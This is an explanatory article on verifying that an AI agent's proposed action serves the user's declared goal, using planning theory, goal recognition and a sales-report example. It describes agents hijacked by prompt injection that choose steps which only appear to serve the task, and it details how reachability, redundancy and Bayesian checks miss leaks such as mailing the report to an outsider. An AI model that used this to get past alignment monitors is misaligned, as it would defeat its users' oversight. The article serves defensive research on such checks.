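# Can software verify that an agent's action serves the user's stated goal?

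## What the check is given and what it must decide

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by using other software, for example to open files, fill in forms or send messages. Most current agents run on a large language model, which takes in the user's request and the contents of the screen and then proposes the next action. The declared goal is the task the user has stated. Before the proposed action runs, a second program can compare it with the declared goal and the actions so far, and decide whether it serves that goal. The program lets the action run if the answer is yes and blocks it if the answer is no. If it cannot decide, it should ask the user. Browser makers have begun to build in this kind of check. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Chrome's version, the User Alignment Critic, and Brave has an "alignment checker" in early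 testing.

An agent can take a wrong action because a web page contains hidden instructions for it, an attack known as prompt injection, or because the model misreads the user's request. In either case, the action may look ordinary. Sending a file can be harmless in one task and leak data in another, so a list of forbidden actions is not enough, and the check has to compare the action with what this user wanted.

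That problem is older than language models. Researchers in AI planning, which works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, have also spent decades studying the reverse task of inferring a goal from observed actions. Their terms are the most exact available for describing the check.

### Actions, plans and a sales report

Planning describes the world as a state, which is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Any fact outside the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are facts it adds to the state or removes from it. In symbols, an action *a* can run in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it turns *s* into (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A goal is also a set of facts. A plan for the goal is a sequence of actions that can run in order and that ends in a state where the goal's facts hold. The cost of a plan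 is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal has a lower cost.

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Send Dana the March sales report." The agent has eight actions at its disposal.

| Action | Needs | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| open_drive | nothing | drive open | 1 |
| find_report | drive open | report found | 1 |
| open_mail | nothing | new message open | 1 |
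| attach_report | report found, message open | report in message | 1 |
| paste_report | report found, message open | report in message | 3 |
| send_to_Dana | report in message | Dana has the report | 1 |
| send_to_outsider | report in message | an outsider has the report | 1 |
| delete_report | report found | report gone from the drive | 1 |

The declared goal is that Dana has the report. The same actions might serve either of two rival goals, that an outsider has the report or that the report is gone.

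The shortest way to get the report to Dana takes five actions: open_drive, find_report, open_mail, attach_report, send_to_Dana. Because open_mail can come at any point before attach_report, three different orders are equally short, and all three are optimal plans. An agent that pastes the text into the message instead of attaching the file takes seven actions, which is longer but still an acceptable way to do the job. Sending the report to an outsider also takes five actions, and only the last one differs. Deleting the report takes three, and the first two are again open_drive and find_report.

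Ramírez and Geffner (2009) point out in *Plan Recognition as Planning* that the costs carry implicit information about what an agent is likely to do, since a rational agent avoids plans that cost more than necessary. An observer can therefore treat a high-cost detour as weak evidence that the agent is pursuing a different goal. How much weight to give that evidence is a separate question, as the pasting shows.

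The table is an action model, a formal description of what each action needs, what it changes and what it costs. It contains no plans, so a planning program has to find them. The older alternative is a plan library, a stored collection of the accepted ways to carry out each task. *Session Analysis using Plan Recognition* (2017) lists the usual parts, which resemble those of a grammar: basic actions that an observer can see, complex actions made up of other actions, a few complex actions that count as goals, and rules that break each complex action into a sequence, with constraints on the order (for example, a user must log in before adding a name). A library for the sales report might break "send the report" into "fetch it" and "mail it", then break fetching into open_drive and find_report, and mailing into open_mail, attach_report and send_to_Dana.

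Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) combine the two. They break tasks down by fixed methods, as a library does, but the actions at the bottom keep their preconditions and effects. In the kitchen example from *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026), making soup breaks down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking.

Recognisers that work from libraries are fast and accurate, according to Pereira's *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), but writing a library is laborious and takes a lot of domain knowledge, because someone has to encode every way of reaching every goal beforehand. The small library above leaves out pasting, so a check that uses it would not count an agent that pastes the report as sending it. An action model has the opposite problem, because it admits plans that no user would accept. Nothing in the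 table takes the report out of the message, so the agent can mail it to an outsider first and to Dana second, and this meets the definition of a plan for the declared goal, at a cost of 6.

### Recognising what an agent is up to

Goal recognition means inferring from an agent's observed actions which of several candidate goals it is pursuing. Plan recognition means inferring the plan as well, including the steps still to come. *SLIM* (2017) gives the example of someone baking a chocolate cake. If the baking goes wrong, a goal recogniser can only change its label from "baking a chocolate cake" to "failing to bake a chocolate cake". A plan recogniser also has the structure of the activity, which is needed to prevent the failure. This takes more computation, because many cakes start with flour and sugar and the recogniser must maintain each one as a separate hypothesis.

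The subject began partly as psychology. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented a system called BELIEVER as a theory of how people make sense of what others do. The subject also grew out of work on conversation with computers. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, argued that people who ask a system questions expect it to respond to goals they have not stated. The same three researchers drew a distinction that the field still uses between intended recognition, where the observer can assume that the agent is trying to make its intentions clear, and keyhole recognition, where the observer cannot assume this.

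Until the mid-1980s, nearly all of this work dealt with particular kinds of recognition in particular domains. Henry Kautz and James Allen then proposed a general theory in 1986. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), plans in their theory are complex actions made up of simpler ones, and recognition means finding plans that cover everything the observer has seen.

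Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, uses an example that shows what a plan recogniser has to assume. A person might be hiking, hunting, robbing a bank or cashing a check. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank. When someone gets a gun, nothing strictly follows about their plan, because hunting implies getting a gun but not the reverse. To conclude that the person is hunting or robbing a bank, the observer must assume that the list of plans is complete. If the person then goes to the bank, they could still be a hunter with a check to cash on the way, even if the list is complete. The theory yields a robbery only with the further assumption that the observations belong to as few separate plans as possible. If the observer knows that no robbery is taking place, the theory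 instead yields two plans, hunting and check-cashing.

Both assumptions are risky for a check on a software agent. The first holds only if whoever wrote the list thought of everything. The second can lead the check to treat a harmless side task as part of a single harmful plan. Kautz acknowledged that, because it assumes a complete list, the theory suits stereotyped behaviour, where someone can write down in advance every way of achieving a goal.

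Later researchers brought in probability. Charniak and Goldman treated recognition as inference in Bayesian networks, and Geib and Goldman simulated an agent working through a tree in which some steps are all required and others are alternatives, of which the agent must carry out one. Ramírez and Geffner made a larger change by dropping the library. Their recogniser takes an action model, a list of candidate goals and the observed actions, and keeps every goal that has some optimal plan containing those actions in the observed order, with gaps allowed. In one of their examples, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Only I and K have a shortest route that includes both moves, so the method rules out C, but it does not estimate which of I and K is likelier.

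Besides the older categories of intended and keyhole recognition, someone building a check has to consider obstructed recognition, in which the agent knows about the observer and works against it. A software agent that submits each proposed action for approval looks cooperative, and the observer can take its actions at face value as long as the agent is at worst confused. After a prompt injection takes control of it, the same agent may choose steps that only appear to serve the task. Meneguzzi and Pereira report in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* that the keyhole assumption is the most common one in the field and has left many of the best algorithms vulnerable to misdirection.

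### The verifier already has the goal

A recogniser has to find the hidden goal on a list of candidates, which in Pereira's formal definition always includes the correct one. A verifier is given the declared goal and has to decide whether an action belongs to it.

In the sales report example, the agent has opened the drive and found the file. A recogniser with the three candidate goals (Dana has the report, an outsider has it, it is gone) correctly returns all three, because the optimal plan for each begins with these two steps. The steps are no problem for the verifier, because they are part of an optimal plan for what the user asked, even though someone stealing the report would start the same way. Ambiguity that counts as a weak result in recognition can therefore be harmless in verification, at least until the agent proposes a step that would do damage under one of the rival goals.

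Nor can one turn a recogniser into a verifier by giving it a list with only the declared goal on it. Probabilistic recognisers, including the one that Zhang and colleagues built, use Bayes' rule over the candidates:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′)

where O is the sequence of observed actions and the sum runs over all goals G′ on the list. With one goal on the list, the numerator and the denominator are the same number. The declared goal gets probability 1 whatever the agent does, provided its actions are not flatly impossible under that goal. The rival goals are there to give the evidence somewhere else to go.

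Planning theory has a similar problem called plan verification. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) formulates it as deciding whether a complete plan is a valid solution, given a task network and an initial state. A check that runs before each action is never given a complete plan, only the steps so far and one proposed step.

The closest classical method that works on unfinished sequences comes from research on agents that make commitments to one another. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) considers an agent that has delegated a goal to another and wants to know whether the other is still working on it. The observer knows the goal, sees every action, and tests whether each one contributes to the goal. Since agents can be slow or work on several tasks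 at once, the observer sets a tolerance, the fraction of non-contributing actions it will accept before concluding that the other agent has abandoned the goal. A browser needs a stricter check, because the tolerance applies to actions that have already happened, and a single non-contributing action such as `send_to_outsider` is enough to cause harm.

### False alarms and misses

A check can raise a false alarm by flagging a legitimate action, or miss a misaligned one by letting it through. An action is misaligned if it does not serve the declared goal or goes beyond what the user allowed. For example, blocking paste_report because it is less efficient than attaching the report would be a false alarm, and approving send_to_outsider because the first four steps looked right would be a miss.

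Strict methods easily produce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues describe a cook who picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate and then goes on cooking. If no method for making soup mentions a plate, a recogniser that has to explain every action will reject soup as the goal, even if everything else strongly points to it. False alarms also do harm beyond the interruptions themselves. Brave decided against asking permission site by site because, in its experience, repeated prompts with little information in them train people to ignore warnings, including the ones that matter.

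Loosening the check reduces false alarms but makes it miss more real failures. Pereira and colleagues tested their monitor in eight planning domains with tolerances of 0, 5 and 10 percent. In three domains it made no errors at any setting. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the monitor caught every abandoned task at zero tolerance, but about one in six of its alarms was false. At 5 percent the false alarms disappeared, but the monitor missed 40 percent of the abandonments.

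Their scoring would need to change here, though. They counted an alarm as false whenever the agent eventually achieved the goal it had promised. An agent that mails the report to an outsider and then to Dana has kept its promise by that standard, so any alarm the monitor raised would count as false.

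## Deciding what counts as serving the goal

"Serving the goal" can mean several things, and many of a check's mistakes follow from the meaning its builder picks. In planning terms, there are five candidates, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Reachability: the agent can still reach the declared goal after the action.
- Some plan: at least one plan for the goal contains the action.
- No redundancy: at least one plan contains the action and would fail without it.
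- Cheapest plan: an optimal plan contains the action.
- Necessity: every plan contains the action.

Because the check runs during a task, "plan" has to mean a way of finishing from the current state. Otherwise one early detour would count against every later step. An agent that has pasted the report can no longer finish at the minimum total cost of 5, but sending the message to Dana is still the lowest-cost way to finish from there.

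### Two tests that approve almost everything

The reachability test and the some-plan test are the same test. If the agent can still reach the goal after an action, then the action followed by the steps that reach the goal is a plan. Conversely, if some plan begins with the action, the goal is reachable after it.

In the sales report example, both tests approve each of the eight actions whenever that action can run. No action in the table removes a fact, so the agent never loses what it needs to get the report to Dana. Sending to the outsider passes because the agent can still send to Dana afterwards. Deletion passes because delete_report adds the fact that the file is gone but leaves "report found" in place. In a more careful model, deletion would remove the file, and the tests would block it until the report was in the message. But if the agent could restore files from a trash folder, the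 tests would approve deletion again.

The trash folder illustrates a general problem. Both tests approve every reversible action for every goal that was reachable beforehand. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) defines an action as reversible if some sequence of actions leads from its result back to exactly the state the agent started from. Suppose *a* is a reversible action, *r* is a sequence that undoes it, and *p* is a plan for the declared goal. Then *a*, *r*, *p* is also a plan for that goal, and it begins with *a*, so both tests approve *a*. One of the paper's examples is a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. If other roads lead back through C, the drive is reversible, and both tests would approve it even if the truck's next package was waiting at A.

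The tests can therefore catch only irreversible mistakes, and not all of those. An action fails only if it destroys something that the declared goal still needs. Nobody can take back an email to an outsider, but it passes the tests because the agent can still send Dana's copy as easily as before.

In many planning problems, no action can put the goal out of reach. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) sorted 30 standard planning domains partly by whether an agent can get stuck in them. In some domains, every step can be undone by another step. In others, which Hoffmann calls harmless, some steps can't be undone but the goal always stays within reach. The sales report example is harmless in this sense. The reachability test can never reject an action in either kind of domain. One of the elevator domains is harmless, but adding rules about the direction of travel or the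 floors that passengers may enter can create dead ends.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives more recent figures for actions with several possible outcomes. Of 1,871 benchmark actions, the paper's methods certified 900 as having a way back from every outcome and 158 as irreversible, but could not classify the other 813. The reachability test would thus approve at least 900 of these actions whatever the goal was.

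Canonaco and colleagues also propose a stricter question, whether the agent can undo the action within a set budget. In their shopping example, undoing an addition to the cart costs 1. Undoing an order that has already shipped costs at least 12, because the agent must return the item (10), search for it again (1) and put it back in the cart (1). They suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking any action whose recovery cost has no acceptable limit. This is a good rule for deciding when to ask, but it ignores what the user wanted, since someone who told the agent to buy a kettle wants it to place the order.

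A complete, valid plan can still contain pointless actions. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*. Their tool lets users ask why a planner chose one action and not another, and it answers by forcing the other action into the plan. In a warehouse example, a robot called Tom drives away from a shelf without picking up the pallet there. When the tool makes Tom pick it up, the planner has him put it straight back down, and a second robot, Jerry, delivers it as before. The new plan is valid, but it takes 23.5 time units instead of 20. Cashmore and colleagues conclude that an action has to be part of what makes the plan work, and that appearing in the plan is not enough.

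### Steps that a plan could do without

Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, worked out what it means for a plan to need a step. They wanted to remove useless steps from plans, such as boiling water for tea when the kettle is already hot. They call a plan justified if it contains no useless steps, and they define several strengths of justification.

The weakest criterion, backward justification, requires each step to produce a fact that the goal or another justified step depends on. This lets some useless steps through. Suppose someone pours hot water from a kettle into a cup and then microwaves the cup. Microwaving counts as justified because it is the last step to make the water hot, even though the water was already hot. Well-justification is stricter and rules out the microwaving, because it counts a step only if the plan would fail without it.

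In the sales report example, removing one step at a time correctly approves the six actions that a user would accept and rejects the other two. Pasting passes because, without paste_report, the plan with cost 7 has no report to send. Sending to the outsider and deleting the report fail in every plan because the goal does not include their effects and no other action depends on them.

A check that removes one step at a time can still miss useless groups of steps. Fink and Yang give the example of a plan to fill a cup with water, empty it, fill it again and put it in a microwave. Removing only the emptying fails because a full cup cannot be filled, and removing only the refilling fails because the cup would go into the microwave empty. But the plan works if both steps are removed. The same problem could allow a leak. Suppose the agent could also move the report to a public folder and back,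 and could attach it only from the private one. If the agent makes both moves and then mails the report to Dana, the check approves them because neither can be removed alone, even though anyone could have copied the report while it was public.

Perfect justification closes this gap by requiring that no group of steps is removable. Searching all groups is much harder than testing single steps, so Fink and Yang also give a quicker approximation, greedy justification. It removes one step, then every step that can no longer run as a result, and checks whether the remaining steps still reach the goal. Removing the publishing step also removes the withdrawal, and the report still reaches Dana, so publishing was redundant. According to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), other researchers later reinvented this method under the name Action Elimination.

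A plan can have more than one perfectly justified version. Suppose the agent both attaches the report and pastes it, at a total cost of 8. Dropping the attachment leaves a perfectly justified plan that costs 7, and dropping the pasted text leaves one that costs 5. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) calls the version with the lowest cost a minimal reduction. It finds one by turning the old plan into a new planning problem, in which the planner goes through the steps in order and either applies each one at its usual cost or skips it at no cost. A check on an agent could treat the skipped steps as candidates for an alarm, but the method needs a finished plan, so the check would first have to work out how the agent could complete the task.

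The redundancy test also comes close to what people ask about plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action. The researchers then tried to guarantee that an action chosen by the user would matter by requiring a causal chain from the action to the goal. When they required Tom to set up a certain shelf, the planner had him set it up, unload a pallet there and load the pallet again, but all three steps could be removed together. A check that looks only for a causal link between the action and the goal could be satisfied by the same kind of unnecessary steps.

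Even perfect justification can approve a harmful action. Suppose the outsider can forward the report to Dana. The agent can then mail the report to the outsider and have it forwarded. Dana gets the report only if both steps happen, so the plan has no redundant steps, yet it leaks the report. Redundancy tests establish whether an action is useful to the goal, but not whether the user would allow it.

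The test also raises false alarms over careful behaviour. Before sending the report, a sensible agent might open it to confirm that it covers March. Nothing in the table depends on this step, so the test treats it as removable. A designer could add a fact such as "month confirmed" and make sending depend on it, but then the test would require every agent to confirm the month. Planning models of this kind describe what is true in the world and don't represent what the agent has yet to find out.

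Language models make a similar mistake when they look for redundant steps. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judge models could flag unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps in recordings of people doing household tasks, with the shortest successful plan as the ideal. In a single pass, four models found between 68 and 80 percent of the errors that human annotators marked, and between 85 and 100 percent of their flags were correct. Their false alarms included necessary preparation and the second use of an object, such as picking up a plate again while setting the table. The purpose of both kinds of step becomes clear only later, and a check that runs before each action has even less information to judge them by, because it cannot see the later steps.

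### Cheapest plans and unavoidable steps

If every action has a positive cost, every action in a lowest-cost plan also passes the redundancy test, because removing a redundant action would leave a working plan with a lower cost. But an action can pass the redundancy test without belonging to a lowest-cost plan, as paste_report does. The lowest-cost test rejects paste_report because it leads to a total cost of 7 when 5 is possible. It also rejects every other detour, however small or sensible. For example, it would reject encrypting the report before sending it if nothing in the action model required encryption.

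The result of the check also depends on costs that somebody had to make up. If pasting had a cost of 1, it would tie with attaching and pass. Planners use costs to choose between plans, and rough numbers are often good enough for that. Here, a small difference between two of them decides whether the check blocks the agent.

Pereira and colleagues used a softer rule in their monitor for abandoned commitments. It flags an action only if the landmarks (facts or actions that every plan must include) don't predict it as a next step and the estimated distance to the goal has grown. Pasting passes because it leaves the agent one step from the goal. With exact distances, send_to_outsider and delete_report also pass, because no action in the table removes a fact and so the distance never grows. The rule can catch an agent that moves away from the goal, but it misses harmful actions that don't increase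 the distance.

The necessity test is stricter than the cheapest-plan test, and it fails on the example. Every plan includes open_drive, find_report, open_mail and send_to_Dana. Neither attach_report nor paste_report is in every plan, because the agent can use either one to put the report in the message. The test therefore rejects both, and the agent can never include the report.

Using facts instead of actions fixes this. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of test questions about planning, defines landmarks as facts that must become true at some point in every plan. "Report in message" is a landmark, and either attaching or pasting the report makes it true. A check that approves an action only if it makes a missing landmark true would approve the right six actions in the example. But this works only if there is one route to the goal. If the agent could also share a link to the file with Dana, no plan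 would need a message, and the check would reject open_mail, attach_report and paste_report.

### Definitions for language-model agents

People who write definitions for language-model agents usually have no action model, so they describe in words what a planner would compute. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for an aligned action by an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent must take the action to serve the user's instruction, not in response to another directive such as a prompt injection. The action must have no unauthorised or undesired consequences. A reasonable reader must also be able to see it as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly. An action that fails any of these conditions is misaligned.

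The condition about contributing to the task is a looser version of the redundancy test. Ning and colleagues allow an action to be inefficient, exploratory or even unsuccessful, as long as it is a genuine attempt. Pasting passes, and so does opening the report to check the month. Trying to open a drive that turns out to be offline also passes, although no working plan would include it. This makes the condition less precise, because whoever applies the definition has to decide what "reasonably" means.

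The other two conditions have no counterpart among the planning tests. The condition about consequences rules out sending the report through an outsider who forwards it to Dana. The condition about instructions depends on why the agent acted. Opening the drive looks the same whether the agent is serving the user or an attacker, so a planner given only actions and states cannot apply this condition.

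People seem able to apply the definition consistently. Three annotators labelled 2,264 steps as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement). An annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space, so the agreement does not cover steps whose purpose is unclear. Of the 1,000 misaligned steps, 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 caused harm by mistake and 228 were merely irrelevant. These proportions do not show how often each kind occurs in practice, because Ning and colleagues kept runs under attack only when the attack had succeeded and inserted many of the other errors themselves.

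Their guardrail, DeAction, also makes good use of a strict test. A language model first checks whether the proposed action is clearly a necessary or standard step, such as opening the mail program when the task is to send an email. If so, the action runs; otherwise, it goes to a longer analysis. A legitimate but unusual step like pasting would then take longer to check but wouldn't automatically cause a false alarm.

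*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines one test for the run so far and another for the proposed action. Let *o* be the objective in the user's request, *Tr* the sequence of actions and observations so far, and *a* the proposed action. H_Tr(*Tr*, *o*) is 1 if the run so far is consistent with pursuing the objective, and H_a(*a*, *Tr*, *o*) is 1 if the action contributes to it. The paper calls these functions oracles, meaning that they specify what a check would have to determine but not how to compute it. In practice, a formal method or a judge model would have to approximate them.

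Their example is a cooking assistant that has to find a recipe and order the ingredients. If it starts browsing for cookware and puts a skillet in the cart because the recipe recommends one, the run has drifted and H_Tr is 0. These steps would still pass the some-plan test, because the assistant could order the ingredients afterwards. H_Tr is closer to perfect justification, which tests for whole groups of steps that the task doesn't need. But H_Tr covers only steps already taken, so it cannot prevent the first step off task. It can also stay at 0 after the assistant returns to the ingredients, because the skillet is still part of the run.

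H_a resembles the redundancy test for a single step, but it also takes account of permission. Suppose the user asks for recipe suggestions and the assistant turns on the microphone to record conversation in the room. Siu and colleagues accept that the recording might reveal useful ingredients and that the run as a whole is still on task, but they set H_a to 0 because a request for recipes does not authorise recording. The permission requirement comes from this example, as their definition of H_a mentions only whether an action contributes to the objective.

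The full definition adds conditions on where instructions come from and where data goes. An action is secure if all of the following hold:

- *o* is an objective that the agent is allowed to pursue
- H_Tr(*Tr*, *o*) = 1
- H_a(*a*, *Tr*, *o*) = 1
- every instruction behind the action comes from an authenticated source, or H_a(*a*, *Tr*, *o*) = 1
- every flow of data from a source to a recipient is permitted

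The condition on data flows would stop the report from going to an outsider, even one who forwards it to Dana. The condition on instructions has no effect as written, because its second half is true whenever H_a is 1, and the definition already requires H_a to be 1. In one of the paper's examples, a recipe website tells the assistant to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation even though H_Tr and H_a are both 1, but the formula would allow it unless the condition on data flows caught it. They included the exception so that an agent could follow a recipe when the user asks it to. To allow that and still block the payment, the condition would have to distinguish the choices the user left to the website from those they did not, which is a question of authorisation.

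The redundancy test is the best starting point of the five for building a check, because it accepts different ways of doing the job and rejects actions that don't contribute to it. It needs separate conditions for side effects and for the source of the instruction, and it must allow for steps that gather information.

| Criterion | What it lets through | What it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Goal still reachable, or action begins some plan | Anything the agent can undo, and any harm that leaves the goal within reach; all eight actions in the example | Almost nothing, unless the action model leaves out a legitimate route |
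| No single step removable | Useless or harmful steps that depend on each other, such as publishing the report and withdrawing it | Steps that gather information, such as checking the month |
| No group of steps removable | Harmful routes that do reach the goal, such as sending the report through an outsider | The same information-gathering steps |
| Part of a cheapest plan | Harmful shortcuts, if they are cheapest | paste_report, encryption and every other detour |
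| Part of every plan | Harmful steps only if the model offers no other route | Both attach_report and paste_report |
| Three conditions of Ning and colleagues | Harm that nobody foresees before the action runs | Useful steps whose purpose is not yet apparent |
| Trajectory test of Siu and colleagues | The first step off task, and single misuses such as the microphone | Legitimate steps after an earlier detour |
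| Action test of Siu and colleagues | Useful actions on a stranger's instructions, such as paying with the card a website names | Useful steps whose contribution is not yet apparent |

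## Writing down the goal, its rivals and the available actions

The tests in the previous section started from the fact "Dana has the report", but the user typed a sentence, which a program has to turn into a condition it can evaluate. If that condition is wrong, even a perfect test will check the action against the wrong goal.

Planners usually take their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file holds the action model, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. For a software agent, a developer can write the domain file once, and the check can read the objects and current state from the drive and the mail program, but the goal changes with every request.

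### What the request leaves open

"Send Dana the March sales report" might become `has(Dana, sales_march_2026.xlsx)`. That line settles several questions that the user never answered.

One is whether a summary would do. It would not satisfy this goal, because a summary is a different object from the file, but it might satisfy `has(Dana, march_figures)`. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a similar example from programming. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings are reasonable, and Lahiri points out that only the user can say which is right.

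It can also be unclear which file the user means, since the drive may hold a draft and a final version, or reports for two different years. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to "make a tower of height 3", which any three blocks can satisfy. But "the March sales report" refers to one particular file. If the translation accepts any file with "March" and "sales" in its name, the agent can send last year's report and still meet the goal as translated.

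Linking a phrase to the right object is called grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured it separately from the rest of the translation. With the relevant phrases marked in advance, the best system got the logical structure right in 100 percent of the paper's new test sentences. When it also had to find the phrases and link them to objects, it got only 46 to 60 percent right. In a warehouse scenario, where "long chair" had to become `bench`, the best model linked 34 percent of the phrases correctly, even with the full list of objects in its prompt. These were small models that newer ones have overtaken, but the results show that a formula with the right logical structure can still refer to the wrong object, such as the wrong file.

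The user also hasn't said whether the agent may create a share link. Suppose the table had an action make_link that let Dana open the report. This would meet the goal only if "can open" counts as "has". Even then, the link may let other people open the file too. As with the microphone in the cooking example, a useful step may lack the user's permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats relevance and authority as separate questions.

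The check therefore needs a list of limits as well as a goal. Some can come from standing preferences, such as "never create public links". Others must be derived from the request, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) ranks among the hardest problems in the field. The paper describes three approaches, none of which yet comes with guarantees: showing the user a readable list of permissions to approve, using pre-approved templates for common tasks, and giving ordinary language a formal semantics.

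### How often the translation is right

A translation can be too loose or too strict. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a formula sound if everything it accepts is something the user intended, and complete if it accepts everything the user intended. (Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.) When software checks an agent's actions against a formula, an unsound formula lets through actions the user didn't intend, and an incomplete one raises false alarms.

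Neither fault causes a syntax error. When Zuo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, 96.1 percent of the results parsed and a planner could solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. They checked this by turning each problem into a graph of objects and facts, adding any facts that the goal implied, and looking for a one-to-one match with the correct version. A planner cannot detect these errors because it will solve a well-formed problem even if it has nothing to do with the request.

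Newer models have largely closed this gap on the same benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models about 60 of these problems and up to two chances to repair their output. GPT-4.1-mini got the meaning right in 27 percent of cases, or 42 percent with a worked example in the prompt. GPT-5.5 reached 93 to 98 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100 percent. Many of the errors were in the initial state, which the models had to write along with the goal. A check on an agent would not need to translate the initial state.

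Problems involving time and quantities look harder. On these, the two stronger models' output passed all the automatic checks in 93 to 100 percent of cases but matched the reference version in only 7 to 25 percent. The comparison is strict, so a mismatch doesn't prove the meaning is wrong. Rosa and colleagues also note that their descriptions were more formal than the way people usually write.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) come closer to what a check needs in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals, mostly for video games, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given action model, and for those the correct answer was to say so. Six models from 2025 answered 92 to 96 percent correctly, with one syntax error among 540 answers. They wrote a goal for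 an inexpressible request 18 times and rejected an expressible one 9 times.

Inventing a goal is the worse mistake for a check. If the user writes "send Dana the report before her meeting" and the action model doesn't represent time, a translator that drops "before her meeting" produces a goal that a late email would satisfy. If the translator instead reports that it can't express the request, the check has a reason to ask the user. An early version of the prompt produced many more invented goals, before Balyo and colleagues added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible.

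### Checking the translation

One safeguard is to have a second model compare the request with the formula. In a small audit by Rosa and colleagues, the model's verdict matched human judgment in only 13 of 24 cases. It rejected 8 of the 17 faithful translations and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones.

Part of the difficulty may be that a model that has just read the request tends to interpret the formula as matching it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having one model translate the formula back into English without seeing the request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. Suppose the goal for the sales report were "every file that Dana receives is the March sales report". This sounds right, but it holds even if Dana receives nothing. A translation is more likely to expose this gap if the model writing it hasn't been told that Dana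 was supposed to get a file.

Amster and colleagues compared back-translation with a single model that saw both texts, using 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements from programming and mathematics. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. Back-translation scored 88 to 93 percent, and the single model scored 80 to 84 percent. Giving the single model a list of typical errors and harmless rewrites raised its score to between 83 and 89 percent. With the strongest judge they tried, back-translation had almost no advantage over a single model with this list.

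Taking the most common of several translations can select a wrong one, because models tend to repeat the same mistakes. In an example from Dai and colleagues, 8 of 30 translations shared one error and only 5 were correct, so the most common translation was wrong. They instead have a model write the specification in two artificial languages, designed so that the model cannot copy the structure of one version into the other. They accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On one set of programming tasks, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs also rejected 96 percent of buggy programs, compared with 78 percent for the best alternative.

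When two versions agree, we still can't tell which of two reasonable readings the user had in mind. Disagreement is more informative because it can show that the request was ambiguous.

### Choosing the rival goals

Recognisers that use Bayes' rule compare the declared goal with its rivals, so the result depends on which rivals are listed. Pereira assumes that the true goal is on the list, which is common in the field. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) acknowledges that the standard definition includes this assumption, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) also makes it, although it uses language models instead of planners.

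When the assumption fails, the recogniser picks the least bad candidate and may look very confident. Suppose the agent has opened the drive and found the report, and now moves the report to a public folder, an action missing from the original table. Nobody has listed "the report is public" as a rival. Assume that this step has a probability of 0.001 if the goal is to get the report to Dana, and 0.0005 under each of the two rivals. With prior probabilities of 0.9 for Dana and 0.05 for each rival, and looking only at this step, the declared goal gets

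0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.95.

The check gives a 95 percent probability that the agent is working for the user, although the action had a one-in-a-thousand chance under that goal. Because the check divides by the sum, this figure doesn't show that every candidate goal fits the action badly.

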